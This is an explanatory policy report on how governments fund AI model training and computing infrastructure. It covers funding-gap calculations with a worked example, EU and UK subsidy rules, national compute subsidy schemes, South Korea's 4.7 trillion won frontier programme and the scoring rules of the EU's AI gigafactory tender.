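funding gap = discounted costs − discounted revenues + value of the company's best alternative.

Discounting converts future sums into today's money. If investors require a return of 10% a year, €100 million that arrives in three years is worth €100 million / 1.1³, or about €75 million, now. The last term is included because a company that could profit from another project will want at least as much from this one. It is zero if the company would otherwise do nothing.

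### A worked case

Suppose a company plans to spend €300 million over two years on chips, data and staff to train a national model. It expects to sell access for three years, after which the model will be obsolete. Its investors require a 10% return.

| Year | Costs (€ million) | Revenue (€ million) | Discount factor | Discounted costs | Discounted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 1.000 | 150.0 | 0 |
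| 1 | 150 | 0 | 0.909 | 136.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 0.826 | 33.1 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 150 | 0.751 | 30.1 | 112.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 150 | 0.683 | 27.3 | 102.5 |
| Total (before rounding) | 420 | 400 | | 376.8 | 297.8 |

The gap is €376.8 million − €297.8 million = €79 million, which is the largest grant the state can justify if it pays at the start. If the company could instead build a small specialised model and make €15 million on it, the gap would be €94 million.

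Development costs in the first two years are €286 million in today's money. If the state paid half, it would spend €143 million, which is €64 million more than the project needs.

The gap is sensitive to the revenue forecast because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If revenue is a fifth lower, the gap grows to €139 million. If revenue is a fifth higher, it shrinks to €19 million, and at 27% higher it disappears. These figures overstate the effect a little, since a model with more customers also needs more chips to serve them. If running costs rose and fell with revenue, the gap would range from about €38 million to €120 million, so an error of a fifth in the revenue forecast would still change the grant by about half.

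The company also has a reason to be pessimistic in its application and optimistic in its presentation to investors, and an official can ask to see both.

### Why the forecasts are weak

Revenue from a frontier model is harder to forecast than revenue from a motorway, for which forecasters can use traffic counts from other motorways. A model may earn money for only a year or two before a rival releases something better or cheaper, and the developer can't know when that will happen. The funder's conditions also change the forecast. A company that must publish its weights will earn less from selling access, because anyone can run the model, so an openness condition tends to widen the funding gap that the state has to fill.

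Governments have been no better at predicting the field. When critics asked whether the South Korean government had designed its model competition badly, vice minister Ryu Je-myung answered, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the competition began in June 2025 and aimed to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems. By the following May, officials were asking experts whether the whole approach was sufficient.

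Forecasts can also be far too low. The mobile operator SK Telecom invested about $200 million in Anthropic from 2023. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) valued the stake at about $3.75 billion after the first day of trading, nearly 19 times that amount. Most stakes in AI developers will do much worse, and a table that varies revenue by a fifth in each direction covers neither outcome.

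Funders can correct for this after the award with a clawback, which can apply when a project earns more than forecast as well as when the company breaks its conditions. In the worked case, suppose the state takes back half of any profit above the 10% return. If revenue is a fifth higher than forecast, the excess profit is about €60 million in today's money, and the state recovers about €30 million. If revenue is a fifth lower, the state recovers nothing and the company bears the whole shortfall.

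A clawback therefore raises the grant the company needs. If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the company expects to return €15 million on average, so a grant of €79 million no longer closes the gap. The company would need about €99 million to accept the same project. The state pays more at first and gets some of it back if the grant turns out to be too large.

Profit sharing works in a similar way, but the state receives an agreed share from the start. It is difficult to decide which profits come from the model. A developer that uses the funded model in a dozen products can assign the costs to it and the income to something else. A share of total revenue is harder to manipulate, though the company has to pay even when it makes a loss.

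Staged payment, as at SPRIND, limits the state's losses when a project fails, but delaying payment raises the cost. If the state in the worked case paid only when the model was finished, in year 2, it would have to pay about €96 million to give the company the same value as €79 million at the start. The company would also have to find the cash in the meantime, which a small firm may be unable to do.

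### The ordinary legal tests

EU law generally bans State aid, which is a selective advantage that a member state gives a company with public resources and that could distort competition and trade within the EU. The European Commission can approve aid that meets certain tests. The aid must be necessary, meaning the market would not deliver the result alone, and proportionate, meaning the amount is the minimum the project needs. The company must also apply before it starts work, since aid cannot have caused a project that was already under way.

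The General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments give smaller research grants without prior approval. The basic public share is 50% of costs for "industrial research", which seeks new knowledge for new products, and 25% for "experimental development", which applies existing knowledge. Bonuses for small firms and for collaboration can raise the 50% to 80%. Training a model with a new architecture looks like industrial research, while using a known method on more chips looks more like development, so a more novel project can receive double the public share. The exemption covers industrial research grants of up to €35 million per company and project. The €79 million in the worked case would exceed this limit, so the government would have to defend it before the Commission.

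Very large projects can qualify as "important projects of common European interest" (IPCEIs). Normally at least four member states must take part, the project must go beyond the state of the art, and its benefits must reach companies and countries that receive none of the money. Aid may then cover the entire funding gap, even if this exceeds the usual percentage limits. The Commission can require a clawback. In December 2023 it approved an IPCEI for cloud computing in which seven states planned to spend up to €1.2 billion.

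These tests apply to national governments, but generally not to money or computing time that the EU's own bodies control and award, such as EUROPA's prize. A national ministry that offered Domyn the same help might therefore have to show a funding gap, which the EU's competition did not require.

The State aid framework the Commission adopted in June 2025 covers clean industry and does little for model training. The block exemption expires at the end of 2026, and the Commission began revising it in 2025.

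In the United Kingdom, a public authority assesses its own subsidies under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. It must consider seven principles:

- The subsidy pursues a specific policy objective, to remedy a market failure or an unfairness.
- It is proportionate and limited to what is necessary.
- It changes what the recipient does.
- It normally does not pay for costs that the recipient would have funded anyway.
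- No less distorting instrument would achieve the objective.
- Its design minimises harm to competition and investment within the UK.
- Its benefits outweigh its harmful effects.

The third and fourth principles amount to a test of additionality, although they don't use the term. An authority must refer its largest subsidies to a unit of the competition regulator for an opinion, but it can ignore that opinion. A competitor who disagrees with the authority's decision usually has a month to ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review it. In 2025 the government announced that it would raise the threshold for compulsory referral from £10 million to £25 million, which leaves more awards to the judgment of the authorities that make them. At ordinary rental prices, the million GPU hours that Sovereign AI offers a startup would be worth well under £10 million.

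### What four countries pay

Canada sets the public share as a percentage, which is higher when companies buy from Canadian providers. ISED reimburses two-thirds of a company's bill from a Canadian cloud provider and half of the bill from a foreign one, for projects of up to three years. The company pays the remaining third or half, so a Canadian provider can charge up to 50% more than a foreign one before it costs the company more. If the foreign price is C$2 million and the Canadian price is C$3 million, the company pays C$1 million either way, but the public pays C$1 million for the foreign service and C$2 million for the Canadian one. The extra C$1 million supports the Canadian cloud industry without buying more computing.

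With costs capped at C$5 million, a company can receive at most about C$3.3 million. It must sign a contract with a provider and start spending before it can claim. Because the company pays part of every bill itself, it has a reason not to waste computing time.

India's government, through the IndiaAI Mission, pays up to 40% of the cost of GPU time from approved private providers. In 2025 the mission advertised a rate of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour, half the lower price that Denain and Wu assumed. Everyone who qualifies knows what an hour will cost, and officials do not have to estimate a funding gap for each startup. However, companies that could pay the full price also get the discount.

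Through GENIAC, Japan's economy ministry and the funding agency NEDO pay part of selected developers' computing costs in successive rounds and expect the developers to share what they learn. This knowledge is a non-financial return, and even a failed training run can produce some of it.

Britain's Sovereign AI programme has up to £500 million and negotiates each investment separately, so there is no standard public share. It awards computing time on four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a route to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing. Companies that win its research contracts keep their intellectual property, so the state gets a system it can use but earns a financial return only from companies in which it also owns shares.

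### South Korea's 4.7 trillion won

South Korea plans to spend far more than any of these and has settled fewer of the terms. Its frontier programme includes 4.7 trillion won of equity, which private investors must match. About 3.9 trillion of that is for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, or nearly $300,000 per chip, so it presumably covers servers, networking and other equipment too. The other 0.8 trillion would buy about a trillion tokens of training data at roughly $600 per million tokens. That price is high for text, which suggests that the ministry expects to license or commission the data.

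#### From grant to equity

The ministry originally planned a grant. At a parliamentary audit on 23 October, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said officials had first thought of giving the work to the two finalists of the existing model competition (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*). But those companies were due to receive about 1,000 GPUs each, and the new programme would provide 10,000 or more. Bae said the ministry expected accusations of favouritism and switched to a new call and to equity to avoid them (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

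The new call addresses that problem because other companies can now apply. The switch to equity doesn't, because buying shares in one company favours it just as much as giving it a grant, though taxpayers may get something back.

Bae told the audit that the frontier model would have between 2 and 10 trillion parameters, compared with 300 billion to 1 trillion in the existing competition. The 10,000 chips should be enough to train it. If each is equivalent to ten H100s, together they could perform about 10^27 operations in a year. Training a model with 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of them active, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, or roughly a month on all the chips. It is unclear whether a Korean team can make good use of them. Bae said that resources alone would not produce a model at the level of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic system whose preview in April 2026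 prompted the ministry's rethink.

#### The application criteria

The Korea Times expected an outline of the criteria in October, but an official said at the same briefing that the ministry could not announce the contents before the budget was final (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, ZDNet Korea). The ministry planned to open the call as soon as the National Assembly had voted. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still did not know how the ministry would choose among them or what they stood to gain.

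The ministry has announced that single companies, consortia and special purpose entities may apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Reuters story. Owners set up a special purpose company to carry out a single project. The ministry might use one to hold the investment, but had not decided by the October audit.

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung wants startups to have a fair chance and is considering giving the competition's finalists some form of priority. He said in an interview that the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to allow foreign investors (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances because the money is equity.

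The size of the public stake is also undecided. If private investors match the state's investment, the state would own half the company. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, has spoken of 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, which would give the state about 31%. The difference affects control as well as dividends, because a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block major changes to a Korean company.

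The matching money may also not be entirely private. The 150-trillion-won Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money, had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related companies by November, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026). If the fund supplied part of the match, the real public share would be higher than the official one. The ministry could prevent this by stating in the call that state-backed funds do not count toward the match.

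#### The December budget

The money comes from a new Future Fund, which the government fills with extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The fund can give grants and loans as well as buy shares. According to 세계일보's *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화”*, Park objected that moving the programme from the general budget to the fund would create a 16-trillion-won business without parliamentary control. 송's *野 예결위 "내년 예산안 구제불능…104조 미래대응기금 전액 국채 상환해야"* reported that Park's party had already promised deep cuts to the programme, which it called support for particular groups.

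The cuts do not seem to have happened. The September proposal's items for chips, data and AI talent totalled 4.675 trillion won, and the final budget has 4.6 trillion for the same three purposes, although the published totals do not list the frontier programme separately. The ministry's whole budget grew by 81.5 billion won in the Assembly, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, which noted that the ministry's explanation was only about two pages long. The Future Fund's project spending fell by 6.4 trillion won, but 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026) attributed this largely to lawmakers moving 11 projects, such as a child allowance, to other accounts.

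The opposition did win a tighter limit on later changes. The government may now adjust the fund's spending by up to 20% without asking the Assembly, instead of the 30% it had proposed, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). If the limit applies to each programme separately, officials could still raise or cut this programme's budget by up to 940 billion won without asking.

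Lawmakers had less success finding out how the ministry arrived at 4.7 trillion won. Park alleged that the ministry had obtained the money with a three-page explanation and no minutes, according to 송's *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"*. Bae replied that some meetings had minutes and some did not, and that the ministry had handed over everything it had formally recorded. Lawmakers could read the draft budget request but not keep a copy.

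Bae and Ryu justified the sum by the scale of foreign competition, which helps explain what the project would cost but not how much of that companies could pay themselves. SK Telecom, one of the three teams left in the existing competition, is considering selling its Anthropic shares. At the first-day price they were worth about 5 trillion won, more than the state's entire planned investment. The company has no duty to spend the proceeds on a Korean model and may have better uses for them. But if it applies, the ministry should ask how else it would use the proceeds.

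### Grant or equity

The state cannot close a funding gap by buying shares at a fair price. If a project is expected to lose money, no investor will pay the full cost of a stake in it, so the state can make the project happen only by accepting worse terms than a private investor would. This limits equity's apparent advantage for taxpayers over a grant, which is that the shares may be worth something later.

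In the worked case, the model costs €286 million to develop, and its later revenue minus running costs is worth €207 million. Suppose the state and private investors each contribute €143 million. To get their 10% return, the private investors need shares worth €143 million, or 69% of the company. The state gets the other 31%, worth €64 million, so it expects to lose €79 million, the same amount as the grant it would otherwise have paid.

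| Net cost to the state (€ million, today's money) | Revenue a fifth lower | Revenue as forecast | Revenue a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of €79 million | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| The same grant, with half of excess profit clawed back | 79 | 79 | 49 |
| €143 million for 31% of the shares | 97 | 79 | 61 |

The state knows what it will lose with a grant, whereas with shares it loses more if the model fails, up to the full €143 million if the company collapses, and gains if the model does well. Revenue would have to be 86% above the forecast for the state to earn 10% on its money. This is possible in a field that produced SK Telecom's return, and a government that holds stakes in many developers might do well overall. But South Korea plans to concentrate its money on one effort, so it can't count on a success elsewhere to pay for a failure.

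There is still a reasonable case for equity. The state may be able to wait longer for a return than private investors, or private investors may be unable to raise such large sums for a single risky project. The company then needs capital more than a subsidy, and the state can invest on commercial terms. Under EU and British law, a public investment on terms that a private investor would accept is not State aid or a subsidy. If private investors put in comparable sums on the same terms, that is good evidence that the terms are commercial, provided the investors are free to refuse. Park suggested that raising 11 trillion won could become a burden on companies. If firms contribute to stay on good terms with the government, their investment is weak evidence of what the shares are worth.

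Ownership also gives the state a reason to judge a project less strictly. A ministry that gives a grant can stop paying if the project disappoints, and it loses only what it has already spent. If it owns half of the company, announcing a bad result would also reduce the value of its shares, so it might prefer to invest more in the hope of a recovery. Bae has said that failure of the frontier programme could seriously affect the national economy and that the government must make it succeed, so officials under that minister would find it hard to recommend closing it.

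The conflict also affects competitors. South Korea's science ministry is also the main authority for the country's AI law and chooses developers for public AI services, so a company that lost the frontier tender could later face a rival partly owned by its regulator. In Britain, Sovereign AI can own shares in a startup, give it computing time and help it win a government contract. The startup may deserve the contract, but winning it also raises the value of the state's shares.

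Holding shares does give a government better information. A director appointed by the state can see the accounts and learn of a failed training run months before a grant officer reads about it in a progress report. To keep this advantage without the conflict of interest, a government can have one body hold the shares and another review the project. South Korea could let the Korea Development Bank hold the shares while outside experts decide whether the model has met its targets. The separation would be weaker if both reported to ministers who had promised the public a success, so the experts would need to publish their findings before the government decided whether to provide more funding.

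## Scoring the bids: the EU gigafactory tender

EuroHPC JU's 133-page tender document sets out almost every step of choosing the EU's AI gigafactories, including pass marks, a scoring formula and several exceptions. Bidders can work out much of their score before applying, and outsiders can see where officials still have room for judgment.

The tender's legal basis is Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150, which took effect on 20 January 2026. It made gigafactories one of EuroHPC JU's tasks and requires a joint procurement, in which EuroHPC JU and national authorities buy computing time together. Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The call opened on 30 July 2026, and its terms are in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications*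 (2026).

### Two sizes of gigafactory

The tender has two lots, each a separate competition with its own places and budget. In both, winners build a smaller facility first and expand it later.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to select | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
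| EU payment per project, phase 2 (unsecured) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get phase 1 running, and public payments then continue for five years. Phase 2 depends on funding from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. If that funding arrives, the consortium has 12 months to expand.

The regulation defines a gigafactory as having three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful existing "AI factory", a supercomputer open to AI developers. EuroHPC JU used JUPITER, which has about 24,000 such processors, as the reference. If all seven projects met only the phase 2 minimum, they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total, about a third of what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI.

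Few bidders will install H100s. The tender uses an index to convert each chip to H100 equivalents. Nvidia's Vera Rubin counts as 7.26 H100s, so about 3,450 Vera Rubin chips would meet the phase 1 minimum for Lot 1. South Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would count as 72,600 H100s, just short of a medium gigafactory at full size.

The index is a rough guide to training capacity. It combines memory speed with arithmetic speed in seven number formats, and 60% of the weight goes to 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which many developers use mainly to run finished models. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and scores zero for that format, which raises the relative score of every newer chip that has one. A facility rated at 25,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be slower at training than 25,000 actual H100s.

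### Who may bid

Each bid needs a coordinator, a company or public body that leads the project and answers to EuroHPC JU. The coordinator must be established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or nationals. Control means decisive influence, which can come from majority ownership, veto rights, board seats, or commercial and financial ties. An EU validation service checks the coordinator's declaration of ownership, so the procedure is much more explicit than anything the Commission announced for EUROPA. The organisation hosting the gigafactory must also be established in a member state, and the site must be there.

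The host state must also have promised to pay its share. A consortium can't control whether it does, and even an excellent bid is ineligible without that promise.

EuroHPC JU then tests whether the bidder is capable of the work:

- average turnover above €200 million a year over the last three financial years
- experience of building a data centre with at least 5 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers
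- experience of operating one of that size
- at least €5 million of revenue over three years from selling computing services to a variety of customers

These tests are easy to pass for a project that EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. A full-size Lot 2 gigafactory should have 150 MW, thirty times the power of the facility a bidder needs to prove its experience. The bidder can also count the combined turnover and experience of all its members and subcontractors. This makes sense because EuroHPC JU prefers bidders to set up a special purpose company, and a new company has no turnover or record of its own. The tests mainly exclude startups without large partners.

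EuroHPC JU also relaxed the experience requirements before the call opened. Its June slides, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), required experience with "AI optimised infrastructure". The final tender also accepts experience with ordinary data centres, so telecom and hosting companies can qualify.

### Sixteen pass marks

Five to seven technical experts and three to six financial ones advise on the bids that remain. Technical quality counts for 40% of the quality score, impact for 20% and financial feasibility for 40%. The overall pass mark is 60 out of 100. Each of the three criteria has its own minimum of 60, and so does each item within them:

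| Criterion | Item | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (40%) | Objectives and technical quality | 8 | 5 |
| | Work plan | 8 | 5 |
| | Location and site | 8 | 5 |
| | Power infrastructure | 8 | 5 |
| | Computers and networks | 8 | 5 |
| | Service, security and trustworthiness | 15 | 9 |
| | Supply chain security | 8 | 4 |
| | Sustainability and energy efficiency | 10 | 5 |
| | Experience and governance | 12 | 7 |
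| | Performance on AI benchmarks | 15 | 10 |
| Impact (20%) | Effect on the European AI ecosystem | 40 | 25 |
| | EU added value, including sovereignty | 60 | 35 |
| Finance (40%) | Investment commitment | 25 | 15 |
| | Business model and market strategy | 25 | 15 |
| | Financial plan and budget | 40 | 25 |
| | Risk management and scalability | 10 | 5 |

The item minimums add up to exactly 60 within each criterion. A bid that meets all sixteen therefore scores at least 60 on each criterion and overall, so the pass marks at those two levels exclude only bids that have already missed an item minimum.

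Suppose a consortium called Birch plans to use a promising new European chip. Its bid gets full marks on everything except supply chain security, where the experts give it 3 out of 8 because the chip has only one supplier and no alternative. Birch's quality score is 0.4 × 95 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 98, but EuroHPC JU must reject the bid because 3 is below the minimum for that item. A rival that gets only the minimum on all sixteen items scores 60 and stays in the competition.

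The missing point would have added only 0.4 to Birch's quality score. Separate minimums make sense for some items, since a gigafactory without electricity is useless however good its business plan. But they work poorly for a project that is outstanding in one respect and weak in another, which is what officials often mean by "exceptional".

The tender gives officials no power to waive a minimum mark for a bid like Birch's. If they badly want it to win, the easiest way is for the experts to give it a 4 instead of a 3. Strict pass marks can therefore push exceptions into the scoring, where they are harder to find because a generous mark looks like any other. A waiver would at least leave a decision that an auditor could examine.

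### The value-for-money formula

EuroHPC JU ranks the bids that pass with a second calculation:

final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

X1 is the quality score. X2 is for scale and service, with up to 50 points for each. X3 is for price.

A Lot 1 bidder gets 5 scale points for the minimum of 25,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 25 points for 50,000, with points rising linearly in between. It can get another 5 to 25 points in phase 2, for 75,000 to 100,000. The Lot 2 ranges are 40,000 to 70,000 in phase 1 and 100,000 to 200,000 in phase 2. Larger facilities get no extra points.

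The service points cover what public users can do with the chips. Half are for managed access to the hardware and the software that developers need to train models. The rest are for finished models and other ready-made services, including safety guardrails and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act.

For price, the lowest bidder gets 100 points and everyone else gets

X3 = 100 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price.

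Prices are per H100-equivalent hour, so a fast chip can cost more per hour and still score well. Development platforms make up half of the Lot 1 price and 60% of the Lot 2 price, and ready-made services make up the rest.

Here are two invented Lot 1 bids:

| | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (X1) | 82 | 80 |
| H100-equivalents, phases 1 and 2 | 25,000 and 75,000 | 37,500 and 87,500 |
| Scale points | 10 | 30 |
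| Service points | 40 | 40 |
| Scale and service (X2) | 50 | 70 |
| Price per hour | €2.00 | €2.50 |
| Price score (X3) | 100 | 80 |
| Final score | 78.5 | 77.5 |

Cedar wins by a point. If a third bidder, Elm, offers €1.00 an hour with a project that barely passes, Cedar's price score falls to 50 and Dogwood's to 40, so the gap between their price scores shrinks from 20 points to 10. Elm finishes last with 63.5 (X1 of 62 and X2 of 30), but its bid puts Dogwood ahead of Cedar, 67.5 to 66. EuroHPC JU can reject an abnormally low tender, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

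The formula also gives a lot of weight to size. Going from the minimum scale to the maximum adds 40 points to X2 and 10 to the final score. A bidder at the maximum scale could therefore charge 67% more per hour than one at the minimum and still tie. Because the public budget per project is fixed, the authorities would then get 40% fewer hours. This is reasonable if the main aim is to have more computing power in Europe, whoever uses it, but it doesn't fit the calculation's label, "best value for money".

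The programme's main declared purpose is EU added value and sovereignty, but the item that covers them is worth at most 6 of the final 100 points, compared with 25 for price. Sovereignty also affects several technical items.

### What the public pays

In phase 1, the EU pays €100 million per Lot 1 project and €200 million per Lot 2 project, or 17% of the project's IT capital cost if that is lower. A project can receive the full amount only if its IT capital cost is at least about €588 million in Lot 1 or €1.18 billion in Lot 2. The participating states must at least match the EU's payment, so the EU payment and the minimum match can together cover up to 34% of that cost.

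It is unclear how often the 17% limit will matter in phase 1. At the price South Korea has budgeted for its Vera Rubin chips, the smallest Lot 1 facility would cost about $1 billion and easily qualify for the full €100 million, but at half that price it would not qualify for the full amount.

The limit is more serious in phase 2. To receive the advertised total of €1 billion over both phases, a Lot 2 project would need to spend €5.9 billion on IT, which is more than EuroHPC JU's lower estimate of €4–5 billion for an entire gigafactory. If a project spent €5 billion, all of it on IT, the EU could pay at most €850 million.

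IT capital cost covers chips, storage, networks, racks, the computers' cooling and power equipment, and software. It excludes the building, the site and all running costs, so the public share of the whole project is smaller than 34%. If €3 billion of a €5 billion project were IT, the public could pay at most about €1 billion, or 20% of the total. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which cites unnamed participants, is right that the public share is smaller than 34% suggests, but wrong that public money covers only the chips.

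The payments also arrive late. Before the call, EuroHPC JU said in published answers that it planned to let bidders choose between upfront money and off-take payments, which would be larger to make up for the wait. The final tender offers only off-take payments. If a Lot 1 consortium gets €20 million a year for five years, starting 18 months after signing, investors who want a 10% annual return would value the €100 million total at about €72 million at signing.

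In return, the authorities get computing time. At an illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, €200 million of EU and national money would buy 100 million hours. That is about 2,300 H100s running for five years, or 9% of the smallest Lot 1 facility. The first contract sets aside about half of the time for ready-made services, which would leave perhaps 50 million hours for developing models, five or six times EUROPA's prize. The operator must provide an undivided block of chips for heavy work such as training a large model, but only on a "best-efforts" basis, so a public laboratory can't be sure of getting thousands of chips at once.

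#### When national money becomes State aid

A state that pays more than the match must comply with the State aid rules for the excess, because those rules apply when a state itself decides to favour a company. A government that adds €50 million because it likes the winner has made such a decision. A state does not make that decision with the matched money, because it promises in advance to support whichever project EuroHPC JU selects on its territory. EuroHPC JU calls this "non-imputability" and says states have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. It warned that even limiting a commitment to gigafactories in a single country might give a state too much control.

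The separation is less strict in practice. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board makes the final selection, and according to the June slides it consists of the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. It is hard to see how states could have no role unless they stay out of the award decision. Some governments are also helping to prepare bids. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* describes a Spanish consortium that includes the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing.

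In a joint bid, a country's contribution can exceed the EU's match. In July, Portugal authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033 and expected EuroHPC JU to match it in the first phase, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). But Portugal plans to bid with Spain, and the EU pays €200 million for a whole Lot 2 project, however many countries take part. If both countries built full-size sites, each would get half, and Portugal's contribution could exceed the EU's payment for its site by up to €100 million. Portugal could reduce its contribution, keep the money for phase 2, or justify the excess under State aid rules.

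The scoring does not test additionality, meaning whether public money changes what gets built. A bidder gets more points for financing it has already secured, so the projects that need public money least tend to score best. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and will operate it even if it loses the tender, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne*. A public contract might still make the centre larger. The arrangement is easier to defend as a purchase than as a subsidy, because the authorities receive computing time even if the bidder would have built the computers anyway.

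### Exceptions in the tender

Several exceptions appear in the document itself, so every bidder can read them before applying.

*Large commercial customers.* A gigafactory must keep its operating data in the EU and under EU law, safe from foreign interference. "Anchor customers", such as the large American cloud companies, may run their own part of the facility without meeting these conditions. This is an exemption because it applies to a whole class of customers. EuroHPC JU wants such companies because they can fill the facility early and make it financially viable. The passages that create the exemption don't limit how much capacity anchor customers may take. The public would buy perhaps a tenth of the smallest facility, so anchor customers could use most of the rest. They must still screen their own users, and the tender allows no exception to this requirement.

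*Companies from outside the EU.* Consortium members and subcontractors may come from 64 listed countries and territories, 37 of them outside the EU, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. EuroHPC JU says Europe may not have everything a gigafactory needs, and that admitting these companies sets no precedent for later tenders. The first point is hard to dispute, since all eleven chips in EuroHPC JU's index come from three American companies. However, a bidder may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. EuroHPC JU can change the list of countries before the deadline.

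*Sensitive access agreements.* A Public Governance Body, made up of representatives of the Commission and the contributing states, must approve in advance any agreement with a non-EU customer that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security. These decisions resemble waivers, since each concerns one named customer. The process relies on the operator to recognise and report sensitive agreements, even though it earns money from the customers involved.

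*Lower power.* By phase 2, a gigafactory should have at least 120 MW for its computers in Lot 1 and 150 MW in Lot 2. A footnote lets bidders propose less if they justify it, and many may want to. The AMD MI455X chip uses 2.5 kilowatts and counts as 6.8 H100s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 14,700 chips and 37 MW. Even if the rest of the equipment doubled that, the total would be about 74 MW, half of the Lot 2 minimum. If most bids with new chips could use the footnote, the minimum is probably too high, unless EuroHPC JU wants spare power for later growth.

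Officials have more freedom after the scoring. EuroHPC JU's executive director draws up the final ranking from the experts' proposal and may suggest departures from it to the Governing Board. The tender does not list acceptable reasons for such departures. How much this discretion matters will depend on how often departures happen and whether the board publishes its reasons.

National budgets can also override the ranking. If a state has money for only one gigafactory, EuroHPC JU can't select the second-best bid there, even if it scored higher than winners elsewhere. Bids that pass but aren't selected go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the board can extend by up to another 12. If more EU money becomes available, the highest-scoring bid from either lot gets it. When the extra sum is between €100 million and €200 million, a Lot 1 project may be chosen over a higher-scoring Lot 2 project,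 because the larger Lot 2 project would cost too much.

### Objections from European industry

The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, made its main objection before the call opened, in a letter to EuroHPC JU and the Commission titled *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). It argued that publicly funded computing should not go to the cloud companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It wanted to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies and to reserve capacity for European users. Other users would need prior approval and a clear European interest.

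The tender partly meets the first demand. The coordinator must be European, but other members need not be. If bidders set up a special purpose company, one of its shareholders can serve as coordinator. The wording seems to allow a foreign investor to own most of the company while a smaller European shareholder serves as coordinator, though that shareholder must have real decision-making power. EuroHPC JU mostly rejected the second demand and requires prior approval only for agreements that raise concerns.

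The Commission justifies opening the tender to foreign companies by citing urgency and the need for capital. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called access to computing on this scale a "strategic necessity", according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) presented admitting foreign companies as a way to attract capital. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware, according to El Derecho.

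The case is strong for suppliers, because a gigafactory without American chips would currently be much slower or not exist. It is weaker for anchor customers, because EuroHPC JU could have capped their share of each facility, or let it start high and fall over time. Instead, it asks bidders for a plan to widen their customer base and scores the plan.

Potential bidders who spoke to the news portal that Fakti.bg cites doubted that enough European companies want to rent computers to train their own models. If they are right, excluding the American cloud companies would leave the gigafactories without their most likely customers. The bidders also pointed out that only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is secure. They must plan for phase 2, and EuroHPC JU scores those plans assuming the remaining €4 billion will arrive.

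The European AI Forum also asked for more flexible national financing because many states had already adopted their 2026 budgets, and later events proved it right on this point.

### Moving deadlines

Under the regulation, states must commit their money before the call opens. EuroHPC JU accepted provisional commitments from states that had not finished their budgets. These were to become firm six weeks before the deadline for bids, or 1 October 2026 under the original deadline of 12 November.

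In October, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because consortia rarely submit bids of up to 300 pages three weeks early.

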